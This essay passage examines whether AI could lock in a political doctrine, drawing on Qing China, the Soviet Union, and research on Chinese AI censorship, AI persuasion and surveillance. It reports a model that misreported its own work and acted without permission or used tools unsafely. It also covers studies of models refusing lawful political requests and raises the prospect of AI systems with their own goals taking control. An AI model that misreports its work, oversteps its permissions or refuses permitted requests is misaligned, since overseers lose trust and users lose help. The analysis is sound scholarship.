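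A rich government could try to avoid this by still rewarding people who studied the doctrine, even though machines did the work. This might work, since few Qing licentiates ever held office and most families would have been glad of the tax exemption and status alone. But the entry degree was also the first step towards real power. Without that prospect, fewer families might think years of study worthwhile, and a ruler who felt safe might stop paying for the rewards. Families might then keep only the parts of the doctrine that were useful at home, as lineages did after 1905.

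### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values fixed. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely but often change what they value, and that people change their values during their lives. Software does not age, but programmers keep altering it, and it gradually stops working properly as everything around it changes. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would be a separate part that could stay fixed while the rest of it learned.

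Immortality does not bring world power either. Hanson finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another, as biologists until recently thought bacteria did. He thinks a takeover would require something like a single AI improving itself fast enough to overtake everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

His examples are weaker against *AGI and Lock-in* than against the claim that immortality is enough. Firms and nations change largely because new people join and old ones leave, whereas the proposed institution would employ copies of the same AI. It could also go back to the original AI, while a firm cannot go back to its founder. His point about software is harder to answer. An old program can remain exactly as it was written and still be useless because the machines and programs it worked with have changed, so resetting it does not help.

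### Old rules in a new world

A fixed doctrine would face the same difficulty. Suppose the Qing court had preserved Zhu Xi's mind and consulted him in 1895, after the defeat by Japan, about replacing the examinations with modern schools. He could not have given a sensible answer without learning about steamships, foreign trade and the Japanese constitution. If he had then concluded that his commentaries no longer suited the times, the court would have had to judge whether he was applying his principles to new facts or abandoning them.

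Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem and say the answer depends on the original goal. An institution that feared drift above all could refuse to think about a troubling question and choose an option that was merely safe. It could stop all philosophical inquiry that might undermine its values and, if necessary, stop new technology too. They are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth because it could do so without changing at all.

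Confucian orthodoxy lasted through reinterpretation that a strict test of sameness would count as drift. An AI judge that prevented such reinterpretation would have preserved the doctrine more exactly, but might have left later dynasties with a teaching that fewer people found useful.

Founders could instead fix a procedure and leave the content open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through voting or moral reflection. The American constitution already works somewhat like this, since it includes a process for its own amendment. Such an institution might last a very long time without keeping any particular doctrine.

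### Errors that every copy shares

Majority voting works only if the copies go wrong independently. Finnveden and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer. It is also a poor assumption for mistakes of judgement, because identical AI systems given the same misleading information are likely to reach the same wrong conclusion.

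The table again uses the 1% chance of an independent error and adds an invented 0.1% chance of an error that affects every copy at once.

| Copies that vote | Chance of a wrong result, independent errors only | With shared errors as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 101 | practically zero | 0.1% |

Adding copies beyond the first few hardly reduces error, because the mistakes they share remain. Resets also cannot correct a mistake that was in the original. If the founders' AI misunderstood one of their principles, every reset would restore that misunderstanding.

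Human officials fail in more varied ways than copies of the same AI would. Some magistrates took bribes while others did not, and in 1911 the provinces broke with the Qing over several weeks rather than all at once. A ruler can sometimes use loyal troops against disloyal ones, but if every soldier is a copy of the same AI, a fault that makes one disobey could make all of them disobey. An institution could reduce this risk by using several different AI designs, but its officials might then disagree about what the doctrine meant, one of the problems it had wanted to avoid.

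A skilled attacker could also exploit a weakness shared by all the AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues say computer security is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage in a centralised one.

### Rivals with AI of their own

Most of these difficulties are worse for a government that has competitors. A dominant institution can use slow or outdated AI because it can forbid everyone else from building anything better, and it can stop technical progress because nobody will overtake it. Neither policy is safe for a country with rivals. If it often resets its AI officials and keeps them from learning unsettling things, a rival that lets its systems learn freely may develop better weapons and a richer economy. Caplan described a similar dilemma for Soviet leaders,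 who had to learn from the West to keep up with it but risked losing their faith by doing so.

AI would change part of that dilemma. AI officials would not envy higher living standards abroad, and a government that did not rely on human support could ignore what its people thought of neighbouring countries. It would still have to worry about being conquered.

MacAskill thinks lock-in is possible without a single world power. A country could lock in its own constitution for as long as it held a stable share of global power. That would be easier if future technology gave defence a large advantage over attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but attackers eventually overcame both. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, provided each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

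MacAskill also thinks a short period of dominance could grow into a permanent one. A world government that was secure for 10 years might use them to make itself secure for another 20, then for 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Five such periods add up to 310 years, longer than the Ming or the Qing lasted. But if each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be 59%. To last indefinitely, the government would have to become more secure with each period, whereas many dynasties became weaker with age.

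Hanson worries most about the people who want to prevent a bad lock-in. MacAskill's earlier book favours international rules to limit competition between countries while humanity works out what it values. Hanson thinks any central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself fix values permanently. Caplan similarly warns in Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism. Both describe a real risk, but neither shows that it is larger than the risk of leaving AI-equipped powers to compete.

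### How reliable AI enforcers are now

All of this assumes that people can build AI systems that stay loyal to their assigned goals. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as the less certain part of their case. In 2023 they wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about doing the same with humans. They also wrote that they could not rule out every source of drift.

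Developers had not solved the problem by late 2026. In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported the decision in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. In the Journal's own story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

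Rulers have always feared false reports and disobedience from their officials. An emperor who received false population registers could not tax or police his subjects properly, and one whose generals acted without orders might lose his throne. The OpenAI model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but evidently no more obedient.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies doubted whether their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. The employees' fears are weaker evidence than test results, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the employees work close to the technology, and their companies have strong commercial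 reasons to want reliable models.

A government might accept lower standards than these companies do. OpenAI was deciding whether to offer a model to the public, while a dictator might not mind if his AI police wrongly arrested some of his subjects, as long as they never turned on him. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that lock-in requires only a fairly simple kind of reliability. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than people, and its values only have to be close to the founders'. A world power could take as long as it needed to make the AI reliable enough.

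A ruler with rivals would have less time. Testing would also be harder for him than for a company, because ordinary use will usually expose a dishonest chatbot, whereas an AI army might have to choose between its ruler and somebody else only once. If developers keep making AI more powerful but never learn to make it loyal, Finnveden and colleagues do not expect human politics to continue as before. They think AI systems with their own goals would more likely end up in control, and the ruler's doctrine would then be no safer than anyone else's.

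## How AI could shape belief and living standards

Rulers cannot yet fully trust AI enforcers, so they still need most of their subjects to accept, or at least tolerate, the official doctrine. In imperial China, lineages taught Confucian duties daily and fed their members in bad years, which gave people a reason to belong. The Soviet Party relied on rising living standards but could not raise them as fast as it had promised. AI might help rulers both teach doctrine and provide for their subjects. Experiments show that it can withhold information and temporarily change opinions. Claims that it could create plenty, or a population that always agrees with its rulers, are still forecasts.

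### China's rules for AI answers

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. The Measures also ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that 238 services completed both steps in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the European think tank CEIAS, puts the total at 611 by November 2025.

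A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to test these services. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values. The rest include discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

| What assessors check | Requirement |
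|---|---|
| Sources of training data | No more than 5% of a source's content may be "illegal and unhealthy" |
| List of sensitive keywords | At least 10,000, with weekly updates |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, with monthly updates; at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it must refuse at least 95% of a sample |
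| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample |

A model should answer questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The imperial examinations also required acceptable answers, but the Qing tested candidates on commentaries that had been standard for centuries. Monthly updates, by contrast, let Chinese companies follow each change in the Party's line. The system can therefore keep models' answers acceptable to the current leadership without fixing any doctrine. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce its strictest parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

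### Political refusals and slant

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also made more serious mistakes. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

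The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology alone does not explain it. Government rules are the most likely cause. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 Measures. But that is a single model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more precise method. They used 72 requests, written as if from an ordinary citizen, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. They wrote three versions of each request, 216 in all, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

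| Requests in English | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Help with organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Help with expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

A Chinese model that would help a Canadian organise a petition sent a Chinese citizen to official channels instead. Nothing else in the request had changed, so general caution cannot explain the difference. A broader comparison of political and non-political refusals gave a much weaker result. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models, a gap as large as the real one appeared about 24% of the time.

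The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 24% of requests to express it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worried more about people gathering than about people complaining. But a government may sometimes want its supporters to organise. Zeng Guofan saved the Qing by recruiting local scholars to raise an army, and a citizen who tried something similar today might find that his AI assistant would not help.

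The models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government but did not ask for help in organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, the three Chinese models that completed the task recognised 95% of these as involving no organising. Companies may be refusing too much because they risk punishment only for refusing too little. If so, the government loses complaints that could have warned it of corruption or failed policies, as the KGB did when it frightened critics into silence.

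Refusal rates also understate the control, because a model can evade a request without openly refusing it. The models did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. They refused requests set in China more often than requests set elsewhere, but this gap was much smaller in Chinese.

The effect varies between companies and between copies of the same model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on benign claims and on claims critical of China taken from mainstream reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about the benign claims and 18% of requests about the critical ones. For ten of the 19 models, compliance fell by less than ten points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83%, compared with 70% for the benign ones). *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026)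 found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, while a version hosted by Amazon gave answers similar to the group's. Some of the control may therefore depend on who runs the model, and a government could lose that control once the model is run abroad.

Chinese state media can also influence models that Beijing does not regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data developers use for training contains text scripted by Chinese state media, and that extra training on such text made an openly available model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus answered more favourably to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Nobody has shown how much these answers change what readers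 believe.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people mostly in Britain and America, where people can easily find opposing views. In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. Models told only to persuade moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original change. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

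AI can persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

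Most of the effect faded, though a small part of AI's remained. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of a 14-minute conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Smaller studies differ on how quickly such effects fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made American Democrats feel almost ten points warmer towards Republicans, but most of the change was gone a week later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that was larger after two weeks than at first. That study had only about 50 participants, so its result is much less certain.

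An orthodoxy would teach people repeatedly, so the decay after a single lesson may be a poor guide. Suppose that each conversation moves opinion by *e* points and that a share *r* of the effect remains when the next one takes place. After many conversations the total effect just after each one approaches

*e* / (1 − *r*)

With monthly conversations, *e* at 10 points and *r* at 40%, this comes to about 17 points, which falls to about 7 before the next conversation. The formula is accurate only if every conversation works as well as the first. This is doubtful because people may get bored or run out of opinions to change. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of conversations with the same people over four weeks, notes that most experiments measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure.

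In this calculation, most of the effect disappears soon after the lessons stop. When a dynasty fell, a Chinese father went on teaching his son to obey him because he still wanted to be obeyed, but a state chatbot would stop teaching once nobody paid to run it. The belief would then last only if the people and institutions the doctrine had already won over sustained it.

Persuading people to act may be easier than changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. The arguments that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already agreed. A government that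 wanted well-attended meetings and public displays of loyalty might therefore get them from its existing supporters without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part, whereas few citizens would choose to argue with a government chatbot.

Censorship might make a chatbot's persuasion last longer, because people would hear fewer counterarguments, but it might also make them distrust the chatbot. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) compared models that participants believed were Chinese or American, and perceived origin by itself did not seem to matter much. No experiment has yet tested the effects of years of AI teaching under censorship.

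### Tutors and companions for children

Children spend far longer with a teacher than adults spend in these experiments, and schooling can change political views. Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, so the economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues could compare Peking University students who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones. Their 2017 study found that students who had used the new books trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. An AI tutor could teach the same material more patiently and adjust it for each child. Whether children would believe the tutor more than a textbook is unknown.

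Chinese middle-school pupils interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) seemed to trust AI with schoolwork, which parents and teachers had encouraged them to use it for, but did not want its help with emotional problems. One pupil who was unsure of an exam answer said that if the chatbot gave a different one, "I'll definitely believe it". On emotional problems, one pupil thought that relying on a machine would stop them from learning to cope. These are a few children's accounts of their own habits, but they suggest that a chatbot could replace a lineage's schoolteacher more easily than its elders.

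The Chinese government has also decided that AI should not take the family's place. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Companies may not offer virtual family members or partners to anyone under 18. They need a parent's consent to offer other companions to children under 14, and must let parents block particular characters and see summaries of their children's use. For users of any age, companies must not encourage emotional dependence or design a service to replace real relationships. The rules exclude educational services, so AI tutors have more freedom.

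The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, sees the rules as a move beyond content control towards AI's wider social effects, though companions must still respect socialist core values. An earlier draft also called for training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but this does not appear in Latham & Watkins' summary of the final version. For now, the government seems to fear addiction and isolation more than it values a new channel for propaganda, since it probably would not have banned the closest imitations of a family if it expected AI companions to raise loyal citizens.

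Lineages also gave members food and loans. A chatbot cannot do that by itself, but it can offer free medical, legal and educational advice, and a government can make that help conditional. The national standard already requires AI companies to set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. Lineage elders had a similar power, since they could withhold sacrificial meat or strike a man from the genealogy. Today a suspended user can try another service. If people came to depend on one state-approved system for work, school and health care, suspension would be a much heavier punishment.

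### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government concerns protest rather than belief. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest.

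Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. People are less likely to gather in the rain, for example, so favourable weather normally brings more unrest. It had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. This evidence is more convincing than a count of protests before and after the cameras arrived, because nobody can choose the weather. But officials did choose where to buy the technology, and they may have taken other measures against protest in the same places. The data on unrest also come from news reports, which leave out many small protests in China.

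The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, for private customers as well as the government. This is evidence against Caplan's view that repression holds back invention, at least in an industry that sells tools of repression. In later work, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of domestic unrest.

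People can still protest under camera surveillance. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police traced many of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance probably made such protests rarer without making people content.

AI surveillance may even reduce a government's efforts to please its citizens, because officials who can identify their opponents have less need to win everyone else's support. A 2021 study by Xu Xu examined an earlier police project that linked digital records across China. Where the project operated, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

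### Whether AI could deliver the promised plenty

A government whose economy grew fast enough could keep promises that the Soviet Party broke. The table applies the earlier catch-up calculation to the gap of the early 1960s, when Soviet output per head was about 38% of the American level. It assumes American output per head grows by 2% a year.

| Growth in output per head each year | Time to double | Time to catch up |
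|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 13 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 300% | 6 months | 8 to 9 months |

At 30% a year, Khrushchev would have met his ten-year target in four years. These growth rates are assumptions, though. China managed about 10% a year for three decades, and no large economy has sustained 30%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that growth of around 30% was plausible if AI could do most human work, but that nobody should be confident of it. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He assumed it would affect only about 5% of tasks in that time, so the two forecasts differ largely because they describe very different technologies.

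Growth would also have to reach ordinary people. The Soviet state had to feed and house the workers it depended on, while a ruler with AI workers could keep the output for himself. But if output had grown tenfold, he could support everyone generously at little cost. This support would resemble the aid that lineages gave their members, but on a national scale, and people would have good reason to avoid losing it.

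Some promises would remain hard to keep. Factories can produce more meat and steel, and robots might build enough flats, but only so many people can live in the centre of Moscow or go to the best university. As basic goods became cheap, people might care more about where they live and which university they attend.

People also get used to being richer. Richard Easterlin and his colleagues found in 2012 that consumption per head in China had risen about fourfold in two decades, yet life satisfaction had fallen through the 1990s and only partly recovered afterwards. They blamed mass lay-offs from state firms and the loss of the housing, health care and pensions that came with those jobs. Growth had not made up for that lost security. But the Party stayed in power throughout, so unhappiness alone is not enough to bring down a government. Soviet emigrants' answers suggest a slower danger, because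 young people who had never known hunger gave the system little credit for ending it.

AI could cause similar job losses among the educated. Graduates whose training lost its value might turn against the government, as some Qing candidates did after 1905, particularly if the government had encouraged them to study. An income from the state would replace their pay but not their career prospects. The Qing case gives no reason to expect these job losses alone to cause a revolution, since only a small minority of disappointed candidates joined one.

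Even very fast growth could disappoint people if a rival country were richer. In the table, the Soviet Union catches up because America grows slowly. If both grew at 30%, the Soviet Union would never catch up, and the gap in goods would widen every year. A government could avoid this problem by comparing the present only with the past. It would be most tempted to compare itself with a rival when growth was fast, as it was when Khrushchev set his deadlines.

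In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that an economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilising, including for political leaders, and that most of them would want to slow it down. This is a judgment rather than a measured result, but it fits the Qing court's experience of reform. If he is right, cautious rulers defending an orthodoxy might prefer growth of 10% a year to 300%, even if they could have either.

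### Citizens who agree by design

MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need prosperity or police to stay in power. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that after AGI most new beings will probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers will be able to choose. With enough technology, parents could probably choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictator could then fill his country with beings who sincerely supported him. MacAskill considers this much more likely than the usual fictional dystopia, in which most people secretly hate the regime. If the ruler were certain his citizens would never rebel, he would have no reason to watch them.

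Such citizens would solve the problem that Slezkine saw in Soviet families, because each generation would start out believing the doctrine whatever its parents read aloud. They might also help the doctrine survive a defeat. A conqueror could leave the old regime's AI officials switched off, but he would still have to govern a living population of believers, much as the Manchus had to govern a country full of men trained on Zhu Xi. This protection would fail if he were willing to kill or redesign the citizens.

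The argument depends heavily on the ruler being certain of his citizens, because a ruler who was only fairly sure of them would still want to watch them. OpenAI could not make its cancelled model reliably honest about its own work, and certainty about biological children is even further away. In twin studies, genes account for roughly 40% of the differences in people's political leanings, but they seem to work through very many small influences on general attitudes, and nobody inherits a belief in a specific doctrine such as Marxism-Leninism.

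A ruler also could not use built-in support to judge how well he governed. Soviet leaders misjudged their position partly because frightened people hid their views. Citizens designed to approve of everything would have no complaints to hide, so the ruler would have to learn of hunger or corruption in some other way. He could design people who complained about bad policies but never blamed him for them, though it is unclear how stable such minds would be.

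Others object to the design itself. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people genetically designed by others could not see their lives as entirely of their own making. On this view, even their sincere support would not make a government legitimate. Defenders of design can reply that parents and schools have always shaped children. But ordinary children can reject what they learn, as many young Soviet citizens did, and the design MacAskill imagines is meant to make that impossible.

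MacAskill thinks this danger could arise without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a democratic society that gave its children the moral views of the day might stop improving. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. Expiry dates would protect a society only while the next generation was free to disagree, because citizens designed to approve of a law would renew it every time.
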